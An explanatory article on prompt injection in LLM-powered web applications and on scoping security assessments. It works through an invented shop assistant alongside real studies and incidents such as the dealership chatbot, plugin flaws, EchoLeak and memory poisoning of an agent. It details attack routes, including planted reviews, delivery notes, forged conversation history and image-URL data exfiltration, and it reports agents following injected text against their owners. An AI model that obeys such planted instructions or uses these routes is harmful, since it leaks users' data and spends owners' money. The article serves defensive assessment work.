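# Prompt injection in LLM-powered web applications and how to scope a security assessment

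## How an LLM feature works and why it can be misled

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model (LLM) act against the intentions of an application's developers or users. An LLM produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Many websites now send text to an LLM and use its answer, for instance to run a support chat or summarise product reviews. A part of a web application that does this is an LLM feature, and much of the text it processes comes from people the site's owner has no reason to trust.

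The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for ranking software risks, published a new list for LLM applications in August 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency roughly means giving a model more power to act than its job requires. Because the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement and recorded incidents are still fairly few, the main reason to worry about prompt injection is how LLM features work.

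### One request through a shop's support assistant

The example throughout is an invented online shop that sells kitchen goods and has a support assistant in the corner of every page. A customer logs in and types that her kettle arrived cracked.

Her message goes to the shop's server, where ordinary code (the application) assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The shop's instructions are to stick to orders and products and to offer a refund of up to £50 when goods arrive damaged. Next, the application adds notes it saved from the customer's earlier chats. It searches the shop's help pages and product reviews for passages about cracked kettles and adds the best matches, a step called retrieval. Then it adds the new message and the text of any file the customer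 uploaded, such as a receipt.

The model turns all this into more text, which is either an answer for the customer or a tool call, a request that the application run a function. Here the first output would probably be a tool call to look up the order. The application runs the look-up, adds the order record, including the delivery notes, to the context, and sends the longer text back to the model. The model might then make a second tool call, for a £32 refund, before writing a reply. The application displays the reply in the browser and emails a confirmation. When the chat ends, the application writes the model's summary into a ticket for the shop's staff and saves a few notes for next time.

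The model only produced text at every stage, and the money moved because the application treated some of that text as an order to pay.

Any route by which text reaches the context is an entry point. The shop's assistant has five:

| Entry point | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| Chat message | The customer |
| Uploaded file | The customer, or whoever wrote the file |
| Help pages and product reviews | Shop staff for the help pages, reviewers for the reviews |
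| Order records with delivery notes | The customer at checkout, the courier, shop staff |
| Notes kept from earlier chats | The model, drawing on whatever the earlier contexts held |

Only the first two rows look like inputs to someone using the site. The third row mixes text from two very different kinds of author. The same search can return a help page written by the shop's staff and a review that a stranger posted last night, and the two can appear next to each other in the context.

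An effect is anything the model's output can cause. The assistant has five: text rendered in the browser, an order look-up, a refund of up to £50, an email, and the summary in the staff ticket. The look-up doesn't change the shop's records, but it adds private information to the context. The ticket goes to an employee who probably has more authority than the assistant.

Retrieved text can steer a model even when nobody intends it to. In *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a retrieval system built on the documentation for his own command-line tool. When asked what the meaning of life is, the model answered as a gerbil. The documentation didn't cover the question, but this kind of search ranks passages by similarity and always returns something. The closest match was a release note containing a sample prompt that told a model to play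 a witty gerbil. The application pasted the sample in beside the question, and the model followed it. Willison called this an accidental indirect prompt injection.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Developers label the parts of the context with short markers, which indicate whether the text that follows is a system prompt, a user's message or the result of a tool call. The markers also indicate how much authority that text has. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the model is supposed to give system prompts priority over user messages and to treat tool results as information, not as instructions. Model makers train their models to follow these rules.

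However, the model receives the markers and everything between them as one stream of tokens. No separate component checks a sentence's rank before it influences the output. Any weight a marker has comes from training.

To study how models internally represent the role of a text, Ye and colleagues placed identical passages of web text between different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only from the marker's effect on that activity. When the researchers ran the classifiers on injected text, they assigned it to the role it imitated, regardless of its marker. Sounding like a user therefore has much the same effect inside the model as carrying the user's marker, and when the two conflict, the style tends to have more influence. The researchers call this role confusion.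 It also predicted the success rate of attacks, which rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) leak data.

The same paper distinguishes two ways a model can resist an injected instruction in a web page, and the difference matters when reading a vendor's test results. If the model identifies the page as outside content, the wording of the instruction should make no difference. If it resists because the instruction resembles attacks from its training, an unfamiliar attack may well get through. Ye and colleagues think current defences work mostly in the second way, partly because human testers who keep trying can still get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Their classifiers need access to a model's internal activity, so the direct measurements cover only models whose internals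 researchers can access. But closed models also take in a single stream of tokens, so they are unlikely to work on an entirely different principle.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers already know a similar problem called SQL injection. SQL is the language applications use to send commands to databases. Suppose the shop's order page builds a SQL command by inserting whatever the visitor types. A visitor can then type characters that end the intended value and begin a new command, which the database will run. This can let an outsider read or alter an entire database through a single form field.

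Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command with a placeholder, as in `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE order_number = ?`, and passes the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value to compare with order numbers. If the text contains SQL, the database looks for an order with that number and finds none.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped that the same fix would work. Willison wanted to pass instructions and data to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, and that injection through the input still worked. Separating them in the interface had not made the model treat them differently. By April 2023, Willison had added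 a note that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He writes that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume the two problems are alike, which he considers dangerous because it encourages them to wait for an equivalent fix. A database executes instructions, but only stores or compares data, and parameterised queries work by enforcing that difference. An LLM has no such difference to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore sees detecting attacks, training models to prefer real instructions and marking out the data as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology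 that lacks it.

David C writes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a proper fix, but he doesn't say that one is impossible. Ye and colleagues locate the fault slightly differently, in what models have learned about roles, which better training might improve. That disagreement could matter a great deal in the long run, but it matters much less to someone assessing a website today. Training changes how often a model follows the wrong text, whereas a parameterised query removes the possibility of input being run as SQL. An attacker who can post as many reviews as they like needs the model to fail only occasionally.

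David C's worry about timing also comes from the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few of them had dealt with the risk. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations breached in the following years. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after about a decade of such losses. Developers are now adding LLM features to most kinds of application, but they have no defence against prompt injection equivalent to the parameterised query.

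### The confused deputy

David C instead proposes a comparison with the confused deputy, a concept older than the web. A confused deputy is a program with authority that someone with less authority can get it to misuse.

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. One customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

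The customer had no right to access that file. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the operators, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write.

The shop's assistant is in the same position. A customer can only ask for a refund, but the assistant can pay one of up to £50. Suppose that at checkout she writes an instruction to refund the order in the delivery-notes field, and a week later asks the assistant an ordinary question about her parcel. The look-up brings the note into the context, and the model produces a tool call for a refund. The payment code checks that the request comes from the assistant and that the amount is within the limit. Both checks pass, and the money goes out. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software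 weaknesses, describes this kind of failure, in which a program forwards a request without preserving where it came from and so appears to be its source.

Hardy's compiler could be fixed because one piece of its code wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so the designers could give each piece permission to write only its own file. An LLM can't be divided this way. The system prompt and the delivery note both affect every token of the output, and there is no line of code where the model stops acting for the shop and starts acting on the note. This is why David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". He writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", by which he means that nothing removes it entirely, since the same post lists ways to reduce it. He suggests that if a system can't tolerate the residual risk, which is what remains after all the controls, it may be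 a poor use for an LLM.

For features that call tools, he also suggests estimating the stakes by imagining that the attacker has direct access to those tools. The shop's developers would ask what a stranger could do with the order look-up, the refund function and the outgoing email. If the answer is alarming, a more carefully worded system prompt is unlikely to change it, so the NCSC's design advice concentrates on limits outside the model.

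### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get past a model's safety training and obtain content the model was trained to refuse. Willison distinguished the two in March 2024. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, so an attack that doesn't involve that combination isn't prompt injection.

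A visitor who persuades the shop's assistant to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken it, and the likely damage is an embarrassing screenshot. A visitor who gets it to pay a refund that the shop's policy forbids has carried out a prompt injection, even if nothing in the exchange is offensive or dangerous to read. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can do, so an attack on a translation page may be trivial while the same attack on an email assistant is a serious breach.

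Jailbreaking and prompt injection can overlap, because many chat products implement some of their content rules in the system prompt. A user who overrides that prompt may jailbreak the product through prompt injection. Some people also draw the line differently from Willison. The security vendor Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems both treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. There is some logic in that, since both attacks work through crafted input.

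For an assessment, though, the narrower usage is more helpful. In Willison's example, a detection product trained on jailbreaks might block a request for a napalm recipe but allow a polite request to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address, because recognizing the second as harmful requires knowing what the application is for. Similarly, testing only whether the shop's assistant refuses questions about weapons doesn't show how it handles refunds.

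### Where the term came from

Several people came across prompt injection in 2022. The AI security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later, @himbodhisattva wondered on Twitter whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to an equivalent of SQL injection and used the words "prompt-injection attack", but few people seem to have noticed.

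The term caught on in September. Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction inside it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. Willison named the attack in a blog post the next day. Within the week, a recruitment company had launched a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and strangers were getting it to reveal its instructions and issue threats. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) says that he named the flaw but did not discover it. He also acknowledges that @himbodhisattva had the phrase four months before he did (Willison, 2025).

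All of these cases are direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types straight into the application. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for*, where the attacker places the text in content that the feature will later read. They argued that retrieval makes this possible because it blurs the line between data and instructions, and that processing an untrusted page becomes comparable to running untrusted code. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. In one set-up, the chat ran in a browser sidebar and could read the open page, and hidden text on that page was enough to affect the model. They also pointed out that an injection could copy itself into an assistant's stored memory and so outlast the conversation.

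These attacks were demonstrated on early 2023 systems, and the paper's account of how the models behaved is largely qualitative, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed now. The paper did change the usual assumption that the attacker was the user. In the shop, a customer using the chat may be harmed by a product review that an attacker posted weeks earlier, even if the attacker has never opened the assistant.

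## The kinds of prompt injection that reach user-facing features

An attacker may never open the assistant, so it helps to sort attacks by how their text enters the model's context. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides these routes by the attacker's relationship to the victim. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, so anyone who can type into the feature can try it. In indirect injection, the user is the victim, and a single planted page or document can affect everyone whose application retrieves it.

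The table applies this division to the kitchen shop and breaks the indirect route down by what carries the text.

| Route | Attacker | Likely victim | Access the attacker needs | Reach of one attempt | Where it enters the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The user | The shop, or anyone its tools can affect | The chat box | One conversation and whatever its tool calls touch | Chat message |
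| Web page | The page's owner or a commenter | The user whose assistant reads the page | A website or a comment form | Every user whose assistant reads it | Nowhere yet |
| Uploaded document | Whoever wrote the file | The person who uploads it, or the shop | A way to get the file to an uploader | One upload at a time | Receipt |
| Email or ticket | The sender | The employee whose assistant reads it | An address or a contact form | One inbox or one shared queue | Nowhere yet |
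| Retrieved collection | Anyone who can add to it | Customers whose questions match the text | An account that can post | Every customer whose question retrieves it | Product reviews |
| Tool result | Anyone who can write to the record | The customer or the shop | A field that a tool later returns | Usually one order | Delivery notes |

The shop has no entry point for web pages or emails today. Its developers would create one by switching on web search, or by giving staff a tool that summarises incoming messages.

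### Direct injection

The simplest aim of prompt injection is to make a feature do something other than its job. In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, easily diverted its chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT and came from a company called Fullpath. According to The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer’s AI Chatbot Allegedly Sold A New Tahoe For $1*, the chatbot helped with coding and recommended Fords. The Decoder describes two visitors who got it to lower prices. Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer, which cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a weekend at a resort. Chris Bakke got the price of a 2024 Tahoe down to one dollar. The AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville* page lists the Tahoe case as Incident 622, dated 18 December.

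In The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*, Fullpath replied that it had counted more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chat over the weekend and that the chatbot "thwarted every attempt and never shared dealership data". The claim about data may well be right, although it rests on the company's word. The claim about thwarting every attempt is hard to reconcile with the one-dollar Tahoe, unless "hack" means only stealing data. Gizmodo judged that the chatbot had done nothing irreversible, so the main damage was probably embarrassment for the dealership and its supplier. The kitchen shop would suffer more because its assistant can pay refunds. A customer posing as a manager could collect up to £50 before any employee read the chat.

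In 2023, the HouYi study tested a black-box attack, which needs no access to an application's internals, on 36 applications built on LLMs. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, note that HouYi drew an explicit parallel with older web injection attacks. HouYi extended the evidence for prompt injection from a handful of screenshots to a sample of working products, but its importance is now mostly historical because the models behind those products have long since changed.

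Diverting a chatbot can also cost its owner money, because the owner pays for the model's answers. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, note that criminals have already hijacked cloud-based models and resold access to them. Their study is the closest published match to the kitchen shop. It covers 17 ready-made chatbot plugins, the kind a small business installs instead of writing its own, on more than 10,000 public websites. Using a laboratory copy of such a chatbot, set up to sell water bottles, they asked 11 commercial models from 2024 and 2025 for unrelated program code. An ordinary user message got the code in about a tenth of runs when the system prompt contained no firm limits, and in none when it included an instruction to stick to the chatbot's role.

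Another aim is to extract hidden context. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) identifies the system prompt as the most common target in the attacks its researchers reviewed from late 2025. Kaya and colleagues tested how easily they could extract system prompts from live chatbots on 300 randomly chosen websites that all ran the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of them. The researchers then exploited a flaw in the plugin, which kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and sent all of it back with each new message. The server never checked whether the visitor had altered the conversation, so a visitor could add lines that appeared to come from the assistant or the developer. Forging either kind of line raised the success rate to about 55%, and at least one method worked on 73% of the sites.

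Eight of the 17 plugins, serving about 8,000 websites, had this flaw. Training a model to rank the developer's marker above the user's gives little protection if the application lets a visitor choose the marker. The makers of the most popular plugin fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

About three-quarters of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues extracted were harmless variations on standard templates. Leaking the shop's system prompt would reveal the £50 refund limit, which might encourage people to request refunds just under that amount. The rest of the context needs more care because it can contain order records and notes from earlier chats.

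Direct injection becomes more serious when the feature's tools have more rights than the person typing, which is the confused deputy problem again. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier study of a chatbot that turned questions into SQL and ran the result on a database. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of command. An outside visitor with no database access and no knowledge of SQL could ask in ordinary English for the contents of the users table.

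Kaya and colleagues tested a milder version of this. Their water-bottle chatbot could post a notice to one staff channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The simulated attacker tried to make it post a link in a company-wide channel instead. Ordinary user messages succeeded in about 37% of runs, and tightening the system prompt barely changed that rate. Success ranged from almost never with OpenAI's models to every time with Google's. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The contrast with the coding test is more likely to hold for newer models. Telling a model to stay on topic does little to control what it puts into a tool call that it is supposed to make.

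In that test, the people at risk were employees who had never spoken to the chatbot. Direct injection often harms nobody else. If a customer persuades the kitchen shop's assistant to answer in rhyme, the rhyme appears only in her own browser, and the shop loses only the cost of the answer. An assessor can tell the cases apart by tracing each effect beyond the conversation. A refund takes the shop's money. An order look-up exposes other customers' orders if the function accepts any order number. The ticket summary goes to an employee, who may take it as the assistant's neutral account of the chat.

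### Indirect injection

A web page reaches an LLM feature when a user asks for a summary or when the model runs a search. Website chatbots have started to search the web too. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, Kaya and colleagues found 144 live chatbots with tools switched on, and 43 of them could search the web. If the kitchen shop added web search to answer questions about spare parts, any site that ranked well for a part number could put text into the model's context.

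A document reaches the model only if someone uploads it. Suppose a customer bought a kettle from a third-party seller that trades through the shop, and the seller wrote the receipt. She uploads it in good faith, and any instruction in it enters the model's context as if it came from her. Each upload affects one conversation, but the seller could send the same receipt to every buyer. A customer who adds instructions to her own receipt is in effect making a direct attack with an extra step.

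An attacker needs only the recipient's address to send malicious instructions by email. *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (Center for Internet Security, 2026) lists emails, documents and websites as places where attackers hide instructions for AI tools. Tickets carry a similar risk, even though the shop produces them itself. The assistant writes a summary for staff at the end of each chat, so if an employee's software uses an LLM to sort tickets, the output of one LLM feature becomes the input of another. A customer's wording could then reach a system that has staff permissions and that she can't open herself.

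The best evidence on retrieved collections concerns product reviews. Of the 17 plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study, 15 could fill the chatbot's collection by copying text from the host website, and none of the 15 separated what the owner had written from what visitors had posted. To see whether chatbots used visitors' text in practice, the researchers picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 36 of which displayed customer reviews or comments on product pages. They asked the chatbot at each of those 36 shops why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 replied with details from the review.

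The researchers planted nothing, so the test shows exposure but does not demonstrate an attack. Thirteen in 100 is probably an underestimate, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several declined to discuss individual customers. The kitchen shop's assistant, which searches reviews alongside help pages, is exposed in the same way.

Many of the plugins increased the risk by mislabelling the text they retrieved. Seven marked website text as a system message, the type meant for the developer's instructions. In laboratory tests on five OpenAI models, a planted passage took over the chatbot's answer in about 29% of runs when marked as a system message and about 9% when marked as a tool result. The attack still sometimes worked with the tool-result marker, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that markers influence a model's behavior but don't determine it.

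Tool results are easy to overlook because they come from the company's own systems. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case in which an attacker adds a record to a job site's database. The record has no effect until another user asks the chatbot about vacancies. The look-up then returns the record, and its text leads the model to answer that there are none. The shop's delivery notes have the same weakness. The refund text planted in a delivery note is hard to classify under any scheme, since the same customer plants it and later triggers it. It counts as indirect because it reaches the model through the order record, and a test confined to the chat box would miss it.

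### Text that people don't see

An attacker using any of these routes may want to hide the text from human readers. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found that about 87% of the instructions they confirmed on public websites were invisible to visitors. Most sat in parts of a response that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends before the page. Others were in the page itself but hidden by tiny type, a colour close to the background or another element on top. When the researchers checked 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements in January 2026, roughly a third had disappeared, and they could confirm only 236 as visible.

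Hidden text matters only if the application passes it to the model. According to Kaya and colleagues, the plugins' copying tools mostly strip out a page's code and keep its visible text, so an instruction in a code comment would probably never reach those chatbots. An instruction in a product review would reach them, and it doesn't need to be hidden, since few people read hundreds of reviews of one product.

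Text can also arrive inside an image. Brodt and colleagues treat instructions in images and audio as a distinct kind of injection rather than another route, because an image, like text, can come from the user or from a page. They conclude that every type of content a model accepts could carry an injection. The shop invites customers to upload receipts, and many will send photographs. If the model reads them, an assessment limited to typed text and text files leaves part of that entry point untested.

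### Instructions that stay in memory

Most injected text has no effect after the conversation ends, unless the application saves it and loads it again. A planted review stays in the collection until someone deletes it, and it can affect many customers. An instruction saved in an assistant's memory usually affects a single user, but it can affect conversations unrelated to its source.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this in test applications in 2023. By 2026, ordinary businesses were trying it. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and asks for a recommendation.

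Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 legitimate companies. The companies were in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Free software for making such buttons was already available and was marketed with the promise of a "presence in AI memory".

The 50 examples are attempts, and they show that companies think the method is worth trying. They can't be used to work out a success rate, because Microsoft doesn't report how many users had assistants that saved the instruction or changed their recommendations. Microsoft says that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot.

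The buttons also make the distinction between direct and indirect injection less clear, because a company wrote the text but it enters as the user's message. The same could happen at the kitchen shop if its chat window accepted a pre-written question from a link, since strangers as well as customers could then supply text to the chat.

Check Point Research reports a more damaging demonstration on OpenClaw, an agent with long-term memory. A user with no special privileges sent it ordinary messages on Discord, a chat service, and the agent gradually filled its memory with notes that favoured that user. Eventually it ranked the user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake system update that gave remote access to the computer. It had refused the same command before its memory changed. This was prompt injection by the definition used here, since the notes were text in the context that made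 the model act against its owner, although Check Point's researchers attribute the damage to the slow rewriting of memory, "not a prompt-injection trick". They are right that the memory changes matter, because a tester who sent the final command to a fresh copy of the agent would see a refusal and record a pass.

The shop's assistant keeps separate notes for each customer. As long as the application never mixes up the notes, a customer who plants an instruction in her own mainly affects her own later chats. But the model writes those notes from everything in its context, so if an earlier answer drew on a hostile review, part of the review could end up in the notes of a customer who never saw it.

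### Pressure over several turns

The OpenClaw case also took time. Check Point Research lists multi-turn manipulation among recurring attack techniques and describes it as building up a request over several messages so that no single message prompts a refusal. Some of the dealership's visitors did this without much skill. Fraser, for example, reached his final price by renegotiating.

Support chats are well suited to prompt injection spread over several messages because customers often return to a point, add details and ask for exceptions. Each message from a customer trying to talk the model into a refund might look reasonable to an employee who read it alone. But the earlier messages, including any concessions the model has already made, remain in the context and influence its next answer. If the application saves notes between chats, the attempt can continue over weeks.

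Kaya and colleagues showed that, with the eight flawed plugins, a visitor could rewrite the assistant's messages in the conversation history so that the model appeared to have agreed to something it had never discussed. An attacker didn't have to spend time drawing out that agreement, because the resulting context was the same as if the conversation had taken place.

This property makes published success rates harder to interpret. Most are based on single messages because collecting them that way takes much less work, so they don't cover an attacker who spends 20 minutes on one chat.

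### How much planted text there is

Planted text can do harm only if a feature reads it, the model follows it, and the application can cause the effect the attacker wants. Most published counts include planted text whether or not it met these conditions.

The most systematic count of prompt injections on the web is the April 2026 study by Khodayari and colleagues. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate sites). They checked both pages and server headers for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, compiled from earlier research and incident reports. They also added pages found through Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines. Because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack, they sorted the 31,206 matches using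 grouping rules and manual review, which left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages.

Only the Common Crawl data can support an estimate of how common planted instructions are, because the researchers searched the two scanning services specifically for suspicious phrases. It contained 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They came from 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Explicit planted instructions were therefore rare on the public web in late 2025. The true figure is higher by an unknown amount, since the method misses instructions in images, most instructions in other languages, unfamiliar phrasings, pages behind a login, and text that a site shows only to AI visitors.

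Website operators had planted about 81% of the Common Crawl instances on their own sites. Another 18% came from material that others had placed on a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. User contributions such as comments made up less than 2%, or 220 instances, which is mildly reassuring for a shop worried about its reviews. Kaya and colleagues' sample included 13 exposed shops, so the route seems to be open on many sites, but few people seem to have used it so far, at least in wording the survey could recognise.

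The aims were less sinister than the word "injection" suggests. The researchers could give an instance more than one label, and across the full set they found:

| Apparent aim | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
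| Improving the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or system prompts | 13 |

Much of this appears to come from website owners who object to automated scrapers copying their pages. Few of the texts tried to extract data or trigger commands, and most of those that did were probably aimed at customer-support assistants. The texts were repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of all instances. Of the pages with an archived copy, about two-thirds already contained an instruction a year earlier.

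Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether such text works. They drew 100 different planted instructions, along with the pages containing them, and asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. In six cases the model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway.

When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, models complied in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models in 8%. When they left the page's code in, models complied in 1.1%. The researchers think the code helps because it shows the model that someone had hidden the text. Errors also explain part of the difference, since pages with their code are long and about a fifth of those runs ended in an error. The result is still a problem for website chatbots, because their copying tools usually produce plain text, the format that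 did worst.

The 1.6% is not a reliable estimate for the kitchen shop. The people who planted these texts aimed most of them at scrapers and never adjusted them to the models in the test. The models had a single task and no tools. An attacker who studies the shop's assistant could do much better, but a well-built application could limit the harm from a model's mistake to an odd summary.

The amount of planted text seems to be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google researchers who analyzed Common Crawl and reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, again counting text on pages.

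### What a vendor's telemetry can show

Telemetry, the data a security company collects from its products while customers use them, can fill one gap in the web surveys because it records text on its way into working applications. In July 2026, Check Point Research reported that detections of short malicious prompts had stayed broadly level over the first months of the year, while detections of long ones rose about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of everything observed in May. Long prompts tend to contain web pages, documents and tool output, so the company calls the pattern "consistent with indirect prompt injection becoming an operational threat".

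A detection means only that the company's software flagged a piece of text. The figure doesn't show whether the flag was correct, whether the model would have followed the text or whether any tool would have run, and it leaves out attacks that the software missed. The fivefold rise could come from more attacks, but it could also come from a new batch of customers, a change to the detector or companies testing their own defences. Check Point Research notes that prompts have come to include more outside content as companies adopt agents, which changes what the detector scans. The rise also covers only three months, and the company sells protection against the threat it is measuring.

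Still, the telemetry is evidence that suspicious text reaches applications in use, which a search of public web pages can't establish. It also picks up direct attacks, which leave no trace on the web. That may explain why the two sources differ so much on what attackers want. Check Point's researchers found that the system prompt was the most common target, whereas the web survey found only nine planted instructions to reveal one.

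The kitchen shop can't learn from either source how often people attack its own assistant. It could learn this from its logs, provided they record the whole context. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined showed the site's owner only the visitor's messages and the chatbot's replies. An owner looking for the cause of a strange reply would see a harmless question about a kettle, but not the review that the application had retrieved to answer it.

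## What a successful injection can do

An injection causes harm when something acts on the model's output, such as a payment function, a browser or an employee. To judge how serious an injection is, an assessor therefore needs to know what the model produced, what acted on it, and which missing check would have prevented the harm.

Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024) reports that the consultancy found a prompt injection weakness in 92% of its AI security assessments and rated 80% of those weaknesses medium or high risk. The figures are two years old and come from a company that sells such assessments. Still, they suggest that not every injection weakness is a serious problem.

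### Disclosure of data

The simplest disclosure needs only a look-up function that doesn't check who is asking. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot, first reported by Sumit Shah in November 2025, that took an order number from the visitor's message and passed it to such a function. The function returned the order without checking that the visitor had logged in or placed it. The chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details, sometimes for several orders at once. The order numbers followed a predictable six-digit pattern and nothing limited the number of requests, so an attacker could have tried them one by one.

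The model emitted a tool call containing an order number, and the look-up function accepted it without checking who owned the order. Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, and it was common long before LLMs. It's debatable whether this case counts as prompt injection, since the chatbot was meant to look up orders.

Kroll gives a hypothetical example in which the injection matters more. A document-storage site has an assistant with permission to read every user's files. The only thing restricting it to the current user's files is an instruction in its system prompt, which other text in the context can override.

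In both examples the attacker reads the stolen data in their own chat window. An attacker who planted a review weeks ago isn't in the conversation and needs another way to receive the data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this possible: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could control, and a means of external communication that could carry the data out.

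Each part is an ordinary feature, and developers may add them months apart. The part that lets data leave is probably the easiest to overlook, because a web address can itself carry data. A request to another server, an image that the browser loads and a link that the user clicks can all deliver information to whoever runs the server at that address. Willison lists 17 products and features in which this kind of theft had worked by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route that the data took out. The models could presumably still be misled, but the stolen data could no longer reach the attacker that way.

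The shop's assistant clearly has two parts of the trifecta. Its private data includes order records, home addresses and notes from earlier chats. Its untrusted content includes product reviews, delivery notes and receipts written by third-party sellers.

Whether an injection can send private data out of the application depends on details that its developers may not have thought of as security decisions. Suppose the chat window displays images from any URL. A hostile review could lead the model to write an image URL that points to the reviewer's server and contains the customer's home address. Her browser would send the address to that server when it tried to load the image, and she might see only a broken image. This would work because nothing limits which servers the chat window may contact.

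Similarly, if the email function always sends to the address on the customer's account, an outsider receives nothing, but if the model fills in the recipient, the reviewer could receive the customer's order history.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had all three parts. Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can search a user's emails and files. Aim Security found that an outsider could extract private data from Copilot by sending the user one email.

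SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes an attack that begins with an email mentioning an ordinary workplace subject, such as how to arrange leave. The recipient doesn't have to open it or click on anything. When they later ask Copilot about that subject, Copilot finds the email, follows the instructions in it and sends private information to the attacker's server.

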